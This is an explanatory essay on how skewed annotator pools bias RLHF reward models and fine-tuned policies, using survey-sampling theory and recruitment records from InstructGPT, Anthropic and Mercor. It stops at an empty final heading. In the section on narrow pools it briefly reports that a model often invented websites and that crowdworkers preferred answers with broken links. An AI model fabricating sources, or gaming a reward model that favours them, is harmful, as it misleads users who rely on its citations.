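# Narrow annotator pools and learned preference models: a sampling-theory account

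## How people's comparisons become a preference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for tuning language models with people's judgments of the models' outputs. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write as a formula, such as clarity or tact. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these picks to train a second model to score answers, then train the language model further to produce answers that score highly. The people who make the picks are called annotators, and all those who contribute to one dataset form its annotator pool.

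The annotator pool is tiny compared with the public that uses the finished model, and developers and their contractors decide who joins it. If the annotators' tastes or opinions differ from those of the people they are meant to represent, the difference can affect the preference model's scores and, through them, the finished model's behaviour. Survey statisticians have long studied how to learn about many people from a few who were not chosen evenly, and their vocabulary fits annotator pools well.

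### The training pipeline

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions instead of continuing text. Next they collect human preferences and fit a reward model, which scores outputs as the annotators would. Finally they optimize the language model, now called the policy, against those scores.

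The standard example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. For each of some 33,000 prompts, an annotator ranked between four and nine outputs. A ranking of four outputs yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. These comparisons overlap heavily because they come from one person looking at one prompt, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them together as if they were separate data points. The team therefore kept all the comparisons from a prompt in one batch. The policy then trained on about 31,000 further prompts, with the reward model scoring each answer.

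Many interfaces ask annotators how strongly they prefer one output over another, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly keep only the choice of output for training. An annotator who slightly prefers an output then counts the same as one who finds the alternative offensive.

Training recipes have added stages since 2022, and RLHF is now one of several, alongside training on problems with checkable answers. Other AI models supply many of the comparisons. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. Companies still use human comparisons and, Lambert reports, often regard them as a substantial competitive advantage.

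### From choices to scores

Nearly all reward models of this kind rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives each output $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When the two scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it rises towards one as the gap widens. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

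Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Take a single pair, write $\Delta$ for the score gap, and suppose that a share $p$ of the annotators who judged it preferred $y$. The average loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$L(\Delta) = -\big[\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) + (1-p)\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,\big]$$

Its slope with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$, so the loss reaches its minimum where $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, which is to say where

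$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the share who preferred $y$. A 50–50 split gives a gap of 0, a 75–25 split a gap of about 1.1, and a 90–10 split about 2.2. Ouyang and colleagues also interpret the difference between two rewards as the log-odds that a human annotator will prefer one response to the other. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise describes training as adjusting the model's win probabilities to match the win rates in the data.

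In practice, a reward model matches the log-odds only approximately. It has one set of parameters for all prompts, and developers usually train it for only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting. When a dataset has only one judgment per pair, the model can estimate the share of annotators who prefer a response only by generalizing from similar pairs.

A 70–30 split can arise because each annotator would pick $y$ seven times in ten, or because seven annotators in ten would always pick it and three never would. Bradley and Terry's model fits the same gap in both cases, because it treats choices as noisy reflections of an underlying strength, as if every judge wavered in the same way. If that were true, any group of annotators would produce the same shares, and it would not matter whom a developer recruited. Who is in the pool matters to the extent that the disagreement comes from differences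 between annotators.

It is hard to tell from agreement rates how much of the disagreement between annotators reflects real differences in preference. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair had been equally contested, that rate would correspond to a split of roughly 84 to 16. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a disagreement rate of 37% for HH-RLHF, a widely used public preference dataset, and adds that much of this is thought to be random noise. Even so, the reward model gives each output a single score, so it cannot record that two groups had opposite preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes more generally that pooling comparisons from many people does not recover a neutral human preference, and that the resulting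 score depends partly on how the developer sampled those people.

### Training the policy

In the last step the policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. Left unchecked, the policy would drift into odd text that happens to score well, because the reward model is reliable only on outputs like those it was trained on. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

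$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The setting $\beta$, the KL strength, determines how heavily this movement is penalized. Lowering $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the starting model and optimize the reward harder.

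*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which does not need a separate reward model. It expresses an output's score through the policy itself, as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of producing that output and the starting model's. Developers can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without reinforcement learning. DPO uses the same comparisons and assumes the same model of choice, so it still matters whose choices they are, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also points out.

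### Samples, bias and variance

The sampling terms are easier to explain with a staff survey than with language models. Suppose a manager at a firm with 5,000 office staff and 5,000 warehouse staff wants to know what share of them would like the canteen to open earlier. The 10,000 employees are the population, and the ones the manager asks are the sample. If 20% of office staff and 60% of warehouse staff would say yes, the true figure is 40%.

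The manager stands by the office lifts one morning and asks whoever walks past. Each person's chance of being sampled, called their inclusion probability, is, say, 1.5% for office workers and 0.5% for warehouse workers. On average, the manager meets 75 office workers, of whom 15 say yes, and 25 warehouse workers, of whom 15 say yes. The estimate is 30 out of 100, or 30%.

The manager's estimate has two kinds of error. On another morning the manager would meet other people and get a somewhat different figure, typically 4 or 5 points away from 30%. Variance measures this scatter, and more data reduces it. Asking 400 people instead of 100 halves the scatter. But the estimates would still cluster around 30%, ten points below the truth, because the lifts still bring office workers three times as often. This constant error is called bias, and asking more people at the same spot does not remove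 it. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, so in this example quadrupling the sample lowers the typical error only from about 11.0 points to about 10.3.

The same thing happens in real surveys. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India during 2021 with figures from the country's vaccination portal. The larger survey, which had a median of 25,000 respondents, overstated the share of adults with a first dose by an average of 37 percentage points, even after statistical weighting. Because the sample was so large, the confidence intervals around these wrong estimates were narrow. A smaller, more carefully designed survey with a median of 2,700 respondents overstated the share by 14 points.

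Where the inclusion probabilities are known, there is an exact remedy for this kind of bias. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, proposed weighting each sampled person by one over that person's chance of inclusion. Write $z_i$ for person $i$'s answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), $\pi_i$ for the inclusion probability (unrelated to the policy $\pi$ above) and $N$ for the size of the population. The estimate of the population average is

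$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{sample}} \frac{z_i}{\pi_i}$$

Person $i$ adds $z_i/\pi_i$ to the sum with probability $\pi_i$ and nothing otherwise, so their average contribution is $z_i$, the same as in a full census. At the canteen, each office worker in the sample represents about 67 people and each warehouse worker represents 200. Among those who said yes, the 15 office workers therefore count as 1,000 people and the 15 warehouse workers as 3,000. The estimate is 4,000 out of 10,000, which is the correct 40%.

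If $N$ is unknown, the sum of the weights can replace it. Gile and Handcock (2018) give this version in *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, a study of surveys in which participants recruit one another, and note that its bias is small in large samples. It is also easier to use because it depends only on the ratios between the probabilities. The manager only has to know that office workers were three times as likely to walk past, not the exact figures of 1.5% and 0.5%.

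Often the manager will not know even that. A sample of whoever was easy to reach, with unknown chances of selection, is a convenience sample, and its weights in the formula are unknown. No weight can make up for missing people who had no chance of selection, such as warehouse staff who work only at night. Gile and Handcock point out that when a convenience sample grows by referral, the selection probabilities still can't be computed without strong further assumptions.

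Horvitz and Thompson's result comes from survey research. It applies to annotators if one treats each comparison as a survey answer and the annotator as the respondent, but the inclusion probabilities are usually missing. Developers tend to buy comparisons from companies that manage their own workforces. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. In statistical terms, an annotator pool is usually a convenience sample.

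Lambert also offers a rule of thumb that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" while data from AI models is the reverse. "Bias" here means the systematic quirks of a judging model, so human data can be low in this bias and still come from the wrong mixture of people.

### The running example

In a hypothetical example, half of the target population (the people whose preferences the dataset should represent) belongs to group A and half to group B. The groups might differ in age, country, politics or anything else that affects taste. On one contested pair of outputs, $y$ and $y'$, 80% of group A and 20% of group B prefer $y$. The population is therefore split 50–50, and a reward model fitted to all of it would give the two outputs equal scores.

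Now let group A make up a share $a$ of the annotator pool, with annotators from each group otherwise typical of their group. The share of comparisons that favour $y$ is

$$p = 0.8a + 0.2(1-a) = 0.2 + 0.6a$$

and the fitted score gap follows from the log-odds formula.

| Group A's share of the pool | Share of comparisons favouring $y$ | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 62% | 0.49 |
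| 90% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 100% | 80% | 1.39 |

With a pool that is 90% group A, the reward model scores $y$ more than one point above $y'$, although the population as a whole prefers neither. Recruiting ten times as many annotators through the same channels would estimate the share of comparisons favoring $y$ more precisely, but that share would stay near 74% rather than move toward 50%. Weighting each B annotator nine times as heavily as each A annotator would restore the even split, provided that the developer knew the two groups existed, had recorded each annotator's group, and had recruited B members whose preferences are typical of B.

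The scores are also only an intermediate step in training the policy, which is what people interact with. Slocum and colleagues prove that a policy trained with a small $\beta$ can favour the majority's choice far more strongly than the majority's size would suggest. The population is evenly divided on this pair, but what does the trained model do if the pool is mostly A?

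## Naming the target population and documenting who is in the pool

In the running example, the reward model's scores were supposed to match a population split evenly between two groups. A developer has to choose a target population before anyone can call a pool skewed. In their account of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues name several candidates: the organisation that trains the model, the customers who build products with it, the people who use those products, and the wider public the products affect. They do not claim that they, their annotators or their customers were the right people to ask.

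Whether an annotator pool is representative depends on the target population. A pool that matched the US adult population would still be a poor sample of a chatbot's users worldwide. For some tasks, the developer has no reason to want a sample of any public.

### Three roles for annotators

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely make clear what they want annotators' judgments for, and distinguishes three roles those judgments could play: extension, evidence and authority.

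Extension means annotators stand in for the designers, who have no time to judge tens of thousands of outputs themselves. The annotators try to answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any answer they think is wrong.

Annotators provide evidence when they know something the designers do not. This may be a fact about the world, such as whether a stated dose of a medicine is correct, or about a community, such as whether its members would find a joke offensive. Designers who disagree with the annotators about such a fact have a reason to doubt their own view.

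Annotators have authority when their choice settles the matter because of who they are, whether or not it meets some outside standard. No single contractor has this authority. Coyne suggests that a group of contractors could have it, as a kind of "mini-legislature", if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to abide by their decisions.

In the running example, 90% of the pool came from group A, and the pool preferred $y$ in 74% of comparisons, compared with 50% in the population. Whether this difference is a fault depends on the pool's role.

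| Role | What the scores should match | Is a pool that is 90% group A at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' own choice | Not if A annotators predict that choice better |
| Evidence about a fact | The correct answer | Not if A annotators are right more often |
| Evidence about a community | The population's 50–50 split | Yes, by 24 percentage points |
| Authority | The decision of a fairly drawn group | Yes, and perhaps even after weighting |

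The last row is less certain than the others. Weighting can correct an estimate, and Coyne allows for weighting by group under the authority role too. But Coyne bases the pool's authority on how the developer selected its members. If four B annotators in a pool of 40 each have nine votes, the group totals are right, but the pool hardly looks like a fair draw from the public.

The roles also call for different quality checks. Developers often test annotators against answers that the designers have supplied, which suits extension. Coyne considers such tests out of place where the pool is supposed to represent the public, because they remove people for holding views that the developer wanted to learn about. Measuring how often annotators agree with one another can mislead in the same way. If a share $p$ of the pool's judgments favours $y$, two annotators picked at random agree with probability

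$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

In the running example, agreement is 50% for a pool split equally between the groups, 62% for a pool that is 90% group A, and 68% for a pool with no B members, so a developer who ranked pools by agreement would choose the narrowest one.

Even the wording of a question can assign annotators a role. With "Which answer best fits company policy?", they extend the company's judgment. With "Would most people find this offensive?", they provide evidence about a community, and with "Should the system be able to produce this?", they come close to making a ruling. OpenAI told its annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne objects that this leaves open whose idea of harm they should apply. Annotators who apply different ideas of harm are answering different questions, and the dataset mixes their answers. Coyne suggests this may explain some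 of the low agreement that developers report, though nobody seems to have tested it.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation by the quality being judged, with separate annotators and instructions for each. A company may reasonably decide its product's tone for itself, so annotators who judge tone can extend the designers' preferences. Deciding whether a model should take sides in a political dispute requires authority, judging what counts as offensive requires evidence about a community, and checking the accuracy of a medical dose requires people who know the answer. The argument is philosophical, and Coyne reports no experiment comparing such a pipeline with an ordinary one. Coyne also does not resolve how a developer should combine the results when two qualities conflict. If the argument is right, a single preference dataset may need several target populations.

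### Representative and diverse pools

Coyne distinguishes representative pools from diverse ones, though critics of narrow pools often ask for either as if they were the same. A pool is representative if its make-up roughly matches the population's, and diverse if it contains a wide range of relevant differences, in whatever proportions.

Suppose a minority makes up 5% of the population and the developer hires 40 annotators. A representative pool would have two members of the minority, and everything the developer learns about that group's preferences would come from those two people. A developer who wanted to hear about the harms this group faces might include ten members among the 40. The pool would be more diverse and less representative, and a plain average of its judgments would give the minority five times the influence that its share of the population would.

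Google's pool for the conversational model LaMDA seems to have been of this kind. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan et al., 2022) reports that 41% of the US annotators who judged the safety of the model's answers were White, 27% were Black and 13% were American Indian or Alaska Native, with some people counted in more than one group. The census estimate for White residents was 75.8%, as quoted in Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Google's pool looks well suited to noticing many kinds of harm but poorly suited to estimating what the average American would accept.

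On Coyne's account, a developer who wants extension needs neither a representative nor a diverse pool, and should even expect one that resembles the designers. A representative pool is the natural choice for learning a community's views. Diversity matters more for judging whether an output would in fact hurt someone, because people outside a group may not foresee how a decision would harm it. Authority requires representation, and some political theorists would add extra places for small minorities.

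All this applies only to recorded traits. A pool can match a population on age, sex and ethnicity and still differ from it in taste, for instance because people who sign up for online piecework differ from those who don't.

### When a narrow pool is the better choice

The case for a narrow pool is strongest where an answer is right or wrong and few people can tell which. Suppose three pharmacists each judge a dosage question correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority verdict is right with probability

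$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

If 21 members of the public are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right only about 68% of the time. If a misconception is common and each of them is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on majority votes, adding members makes the majority more accurate when each member is more likely than not to be right, and less accurate when each is more likely to be wrong.

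Annotators without special knowledge miss errors in practice. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that crowdworkers at Anthropic often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Anthropic's detailed instructions had warned them that the model often invented websites. A representative sample of the public would probably have done no better at checking links, and a reward model fitted to its choices would have learned to favour invented links.

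The argument applies less widely than it first appears to. It assumes that annotators make independent mistakes, but pharmacists who learned from the same textbook may share an error. Many questions with a correct answer are also partly a matter of taste. Two replies about alcohol and a common painkiller may both be accurate while one is much sterner, and pharmacists have no special knowledge of which tone patients prefer. The reward model's score then reflects the pharmacists' taste in tone as well as their knowledge.

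### InstructGPT's contractors

Ouyang and colleagues found their 40 or so contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. They wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful outputs. Their screening had four parts:

1. Candidates flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
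2. Candidates ranked several outputs by quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
3. Candidates wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% for agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written replies, then used their judgment to make the final choice. They say they relied on the fourth question because they could not legally hire by demographic group.

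Coyne classes InstructGPT mainly as extension, and on that reading the agreement tests worked as they should. But they were poorly suited to the stated aim of serving many groups, because if the researchers' preferences resembled group A's, the tests would have selected more annotators from group A. OpenAI also hired a second set of annotators without screening, but used them only for evaluation.

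The published demographics come from a voluntary, anonymous survey that 19 contractors answered. About three quarters were under 35 and none was 65 or older. Nearly 90% had at least an undergraduate degree. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

With so few respondents, each person counts for about five percentage points, and little can be inferred about the contractors who did not answer. Three respondents were American, so the true American share in a pool of 40 could range from about 8%, if none of the nonrespondents were American, to above 60%, if all of them were.

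OpenAI's pools also changed from one project to the next. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) surveyed 21 annotators for an earlier system that summarised text, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and found them more likely to be White and American. In the InstructGPT survey, fewer than a third of respondents were White. A company's name is therefore a poor guide to who judged its models' outputs. Stiennon and colleagues argued that annotators should include members of the groups a model affects, but Coyne points out that the researchers defined a good summary by their own judgment.

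Researchers and customers, as well as annotators, shaped InstructGPT with their preferences. The researchers wrote the annotators' instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Customers supplied most of the prompts, and for most of the project OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this skewed the customer group towards the company's own networks. Most comparisons received only one annotator's judgement, for reasons of cost, so the data seldom show where a second annotator would have disagreed.

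Ouyang and colleagues deliberately kept the team small so that they could talk with contractors who worked on the project full time. That is sensible for extension, and they say explicitly that the group did not represent the full range of people who would use the models.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic chose its annotators differently, but its pool was just as concentrated. Bai and colleagues collected about 162,000 comparisons. In some conversations, annotators asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two replies. In others, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, which is called red teaming.

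The researchers started with experienced US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About 20 people produced some 80% of the data. The researchers read samples of these people's conversations and kept working with those whose writing was sophisticated and varied. They did not select workers for agreement with the researchers' choices, and later found that the crowdworkers agreed with them only about 63% of the time. The average worker would have fallen below OpenAI's agreement cutoff, though the tasks were different.

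This "select" group grew to around 30 people, half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork. In a typical week the Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons, partly because Anthropic paid them by the task and paid the Upwork contractors by the hour. On average, each Mechanical Turk worker therefore contributed roughly four to six times as many comparisons as each Upwork contractor.

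The wider red-teaming group shows the same pattern. According to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, its 324 members held 38,961 conversations, and about 50 prolific workers accounted for roughly 80% of these. Those workers averaged more than 600 conversations each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. Anthropic's team repeated its main analysis while controlling for prolific workers and found little change. But that analysis measured how well the attacks worked, so it does not show whose preferences the reward model learned.

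When work is concentrated among some annotators, a group's share of the pool can differ from its share of the training data. In the running example's formula, $p = 0.2 + 0.6a$, $a$ is group A's share of the annotators, which is correct only if everyone does the same amount of work. If the pool has ten A annotators and ten B annotators, and each A annotator completes nine times as many comparisons as each B annotator, the pool is balanced by head count, but group A supplies 90% of the training data and the fitted score gap is 1.05 instead of 0.

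Of the 324 red-teamers, 115 answered a demographic survey. About two thirds of them had a college degree, compared with one third of the US population, and none was under 25. Among the 28 select workers who answered a separate survey, none was 55 or older. Both surveys were anonymous, and Anthropic's researchers note that they therefore could not examine whether a person's background affected the attacks. The anonymity also makes it impossible to tell how many of the 50 prolific workers are among the 115 respondents.

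People outside the United States had no chance of selection. Bai and colleagues tried international workers but judged their data to be of considerably lower quality, based on spot checks, not a systematic study. Excluding these workers may have been a reasonable decision about quality, but it also defined the population the sample could represent, and reweighting could not change that.

Coyne classes this project as evidence because the researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. The researchers also hoped for some "wisdom of the crowd", but about 20 people did most of the work, which is few people for that purpose. But the researchers also gave daily guidance over Slack, and their longer instructions marked sample answers as terrible or great. On honesty at least, the annotators were therefore partly extending Anthropic's own view.

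### Expert marketplaces and paid referrals

Professional workforces have replaced crowdworkers as the typical source of data, and Lambert reports that they now generate it for the most popular language models. Mercor, a San Francisco start-up that recruits these workers, advertises more than 100,000 experts in fields such as engineering, law and medicine, at an average of $106 an hour. Fewer work at any one time. Kelley (2026), in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work*, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day.

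Mercor recruits partly by paying people to refer their contacts. Anyone can refer people, including those who do not work for the company. Referrers share a personal link and receive 20% of a recruit's earnings, up to a cap, if the recruit signs up through the link, confirms the referral and starts paid work. Referrers can also upload their LinkedIn contacts, which Mercor's software compares with open roles. If the referrer approves, Mercor approaches promising contacts itself. Referrers can vouch for candidates they have worked or studied with, and the team making the hiring decision sees the endorsement.

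The advertised reward is $250 to $15,000 per referral, but Mercor's rules imply much less for ordinary hourly work. Mercor caps the referrer's income from an hourly contract at four times the recruit's hourly rate, and the referrer reaches that cap after the recruit has worked 20 hours. At the advertised average pay, the cap is $424. A $15,000 payment would require an hourly rate of $3,750, so the largest rewards presumably come from contracts paid by the task, for which Mercor sets the cap separately.

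The rules also influence whom people refer. Mercor suggests people with doctorates, doctors, lawyers, senior engineers and academic olympiad medallists, preferably people the referrer has worked with. One referrer's link can bring in up to 100 sign-ups in any 30 days, so a few active referrers could in principle recruit a large part of a project's workforce. Mercor also allows referrers to find candidates through paid job advertisements, so some referrers don't know the people they refer.

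On its referral page Mercor also states that referrals are "10× more likely to get hired". The company gives no baseline, time period or method. It does not specify whether the comparison is with all other applicants or with similar ones, and Mercor's guide for referrers states that there is "no definitive conversion rate". Taken at face value, the claim still leaves open how many of the people hired came by referral. If a share $f$ of applicants are referred and each is ten times as likely to succeed, their share of the people hired is

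$$\frac{10f}{1 + 9f}$$

With 1% of applicants referred, this is about 9%. With 10%, it is 53%.

A tenfold difference would not mean that the referral caused the hiring. Referrers may know good candidates, and the matching software selects the most suitable contacts before anyone approaches them. The endorsement could also sway the hiring team.

A marketing page is good evidence that the programme exists and of what the company tells potential referrers. The payment rules are stronger evidence because Mercor has to make payments under them. Neither source shows how the experts' preferences compare with other people's, which laboratory used their work, or how much of that work consists of comparing outputs. Lambert notes that developers also pay people to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

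Laboratories publish little about who is in their annotator pools. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the whole procedure, and outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models. Vendors' client lists are also unreliable, because some vendors have named companies they never worked with. The default contracts often forbid buyers to publish what they make from the data. The demographic tables from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic describe crowdworkers and contractors from 2020 to 2022. Research datasets such as PRISM, which documents its participants, are the exception.

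### What to record for each annotator

Most of the uncertainty about these pools comes from missing records, which a developer can collect cheaply during recruitment and can seldom reconstruct afterwards. Each annotator needs a random identifier that also appears on every comparison they make. Under that identifier the developer, or the vendor on its behalf, should keep the following:

- **Route into the pool.** This means the identifier of the person who referred them, or the platform or advertisement that brought them in, with the date. Mercor already stores one referrer per person in order to pay commissions. Its records will miss people who heard about the work from a friend and then applied directly.
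- **Screening.** The developer should note each test, the score, the cutoff and whose answers served as the standard. It needs the same details for applicants who failed, because without them nobody can work out whether a test removed one group more than another.
- **Amount of work.** The record should give the number of judgments, the kinds of prompt and the version of the instructions in force at the time.
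- **Traits expected to affect the answers.** These depend on the task. Country and first language may matter for tone, political views for disputed topics, and training and specialty for medical questions.

The developer should record annotators' traits in the same categories as the population figures it plans to compare them with. Whether the form lets people choose more than one category can also affect the comparison. The ethnicity counts in Anthropic's survey add up to exactly 115, the number of respondents, so each person seems to have chosen one category, and only one appears as Hispanic. Someone who was both White and Hispanic would have had to leave one out. OpenAI's percentages add up to more than 100, so its contractors could choose several.

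Linking traits to judgments reduces annotators' privacy. In a survey of 19 people, a nationality reported in 5% of the answers belongs to a single contractor, who can be identified. The developer can store the traits apart from names and payment details, and publish only totals. Annotators also need to know that their answers will not affect their work. Stiennon and colleagues told their annotators that the survey had no bearing on hiring or firing.

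Developers should publish the pool's composition by number of judgments as well as by number of people. The 50 most prolific workers in Anthropic's red-teaming group were about 15% of its members but supplied 80% of the data, so a table that counts only people understates their contribution. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022), which concerns a different kind of annotation, has a table that counts annotations. Women who gave their gender produced 28.4% of them, men who gave theirs produced 24.7%, and people who skipped the question produced 46.1%. Women's share could therefore be anywhere between 28% and 75%.

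## Measuring how much the first recruits determine the rest of the pool

A developer that records who referred each annotator can draw the pool as a set of referral trees, each starting with one person whom the developer or its vendor recruited directly. People tend to refer others like themselves, so the choice of these first recruits can affect who joins after them.

For nearly thirty years, survey statisticians have studied how fast the first recruits' influence fades. Nobody seems to have published the referral trees behind an annotator pool, so the evidence below comes from surveys and simulations, and applying it to annotators is an inference.

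### Respondent-driven sampling

In chain referral, participants recruit further participants. This method can reach people who appear on no list, such as people who inject drugs, but it over-represents people with many friends and people close to the first recruits. *Respondent-Driven Sampling: A New Approach to the Study of Hidden Populations* (Heckathorn, 1997) introduced respondent-driven sampling (RDS), a variant meant to reduce these biases.

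Researchers begin with a few people they can already reach, called seeds. *Network Model-Assisted Inference from Respondent-Driven Sampling Data* (2018) gives 3 to 12 as the typical number. Each seed answers a questionnaire and receives two or three numbered coupons to pass to other members of the target population. The people who come in with those coupons form the first wave. They receive coupons in turn, and their recruits form the second wave.

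Participants earn one payment for taking part and another for each person they recruit. *Diagnostics for Respondent-driven Sampling* (Gile, Johnston and Salganik, 2024) describes 12 studies in the Dominican Republic that paid the equivalent of $9 for the first interview and $3 per recruit, for up to three recruits. Researchers use coupon numbers to track who recruited whom. Participants also report how many members of the population they know.

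Researchers use that number as a weight. If everyone passes coupons at random among their contacts, then after many waves a person's chance of being the next recruit is proportional to how many contacts they have. Write $d_i$ for person $i$'s number of contacts and $z_i$ for their answer. The usual estimate of the population average, called the Volz–Heckathorn estimator, is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum_{i} z_i/d_i}{\sum_{i} 1/d_i}$$

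where both sums run over the sample. This is the ratio form of Horvitz and Thompson's estimator, with the number of contacts standing in for the unknown inclusion probability. Someone with 20 contacts counts half as much as someone with 10.

Salganik and Heckathorn (2004), in *Sampling and Estimation in Hidden Populations Using Respondent-Driven Sampling*, claimed that RDS estimates are "asymptotically unbiased no matter how the seeds are selected", meaning that the bias approaches zero as the sample grows. They recommended giving each person few coupons, so that a sample of a given size runs through more waves and can move further from its seeds.

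*Randomized Recruitment Driven Sampling* (Visokay, Boudreau and colleagues, 2026) lists six assumptions that the claim depends on. The right-hand column of the table compares them with what is known, mainly from Mercor's referral rules, about annotators who join by paid referral.

| RDS assumption | Annotators recruited by paid referral |
|---|---|
| Participants choose recruits at random from their contacts | Mercor suggests whom to refer, such as doctors, lawyers and former colleagues |
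| They report their number of contacts accurately | The developer would have to add the question |
| A person could enter the sample more than once | People join once, as they do in real RDS studies |
| The network connects the whole population | Doubtful across languages and countries |
| Chains run for enough waves, typically six or more | Unknown, but one Mercor link can bring in 100 sign-ups in 30 days, which favours wide, shallow trees |
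| Contacts are mutual | Doubtful where referrers find strangers through advertisements |

The first assumption often fails even in careful surveys. Visokay and colleagues point out that field manuals tell participants to follow rules of thumb, such as choosing people who do not know one another. Participants who are paid only for completed interviews also have a reason to pick people likely to complete one. Mercor's payment rules give referrers a similar reason to pick people they expect to be hired.

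### How fast a referral chain forgets its seed

Suppose that a member of group A refers another A with probability $a$, and a member of group B refers another B with probability $b$. (Earlier formulas used $a$ for group A's share of the pool.) Write $s_k$ for the expected share of A in wave $k$. Members of A in the next wave come either from A recruiters who refer their own kind or from B recruiters who don't:

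$$s_{k+1} = a\,s_k + (1-b)(1-s_k)$$

If the share settles at some value $s^*$, then putting $s^*$ on both sides of the equation gives

$$s^* = \frac{1-b}{2-a-b}$$

Subtracting $s^*$ from both sides of the first equation then gives

$$s_{k+1} - s^* = (a+b-1)\,(s_k - s^*)$$

Each wave multiplies the gap between the pool's current composition and its long-run value by $\lambda_2 = a+b-1$, the second eigenvalue of the two-by-two matrix of referral probabilities (the first is always 1). $\lambda_2$ is 0 when people refer without regard to group, so the first wave already has the long-run composition, and 1 when people refer only within their own group, so the chain never leaves the seed's group.

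In the running example, suppose each person refers someone from their own group 90% of the time, so that $a = b = 0.9$. The long-run share of A is then 50%, which matches the target population, and $\lambda_2$ is 0.8. A vendor starts from a single seed in group A, and everyone refers two people.

| Wave | People in the wave | Expected share of A in the wave | Expected share of A in the pool so far |
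|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the seed) | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 90% | 93% |
| 2 | 4 | 82% | 87% |
| 3 | 8 | 76% | 81% |
| 4 | 16 | 70% | 75% |
| 5 | 32 | 66% | 71% |

After five waves, the pool has 63 members and is about 71% A. The fitted score gap between $y$ and $y'$ is then about half a point instead of 0.

More waves would shrink the gap slowly. The gap in the latest wave would take 15 waves to fall below two points, and a tree in which everyone refers two people would by then have 65,535 members. The shape of the tree matters more than its size. If each person referred only one other, a chain of 63 people would be about 54% A. If each person referred seven, a pool of 57 would need only two waves after the seed and would be about 83% A. However, a developer can't simply require single chains, because they end as soon as somebody refers nobody.

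The contact weights do not remove this error. If members of A and B have equally many contacts, all the weights are equal and the weighted share of A is still 71%. Starting with one seed from each group removes the error on average. The expected share of A is then 50% in every wave, although individual pools will vary around that figure.

The derivation also assumes that both groups refer equally many people. If each A refers two people and each B only one, with $a$ and $b$ still at 0.9, the long-run share of A rises from 50% to 82%. Referral rates can easily differ when one group hears about the work earlier or has more use for the referral payments.

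### What simulations found

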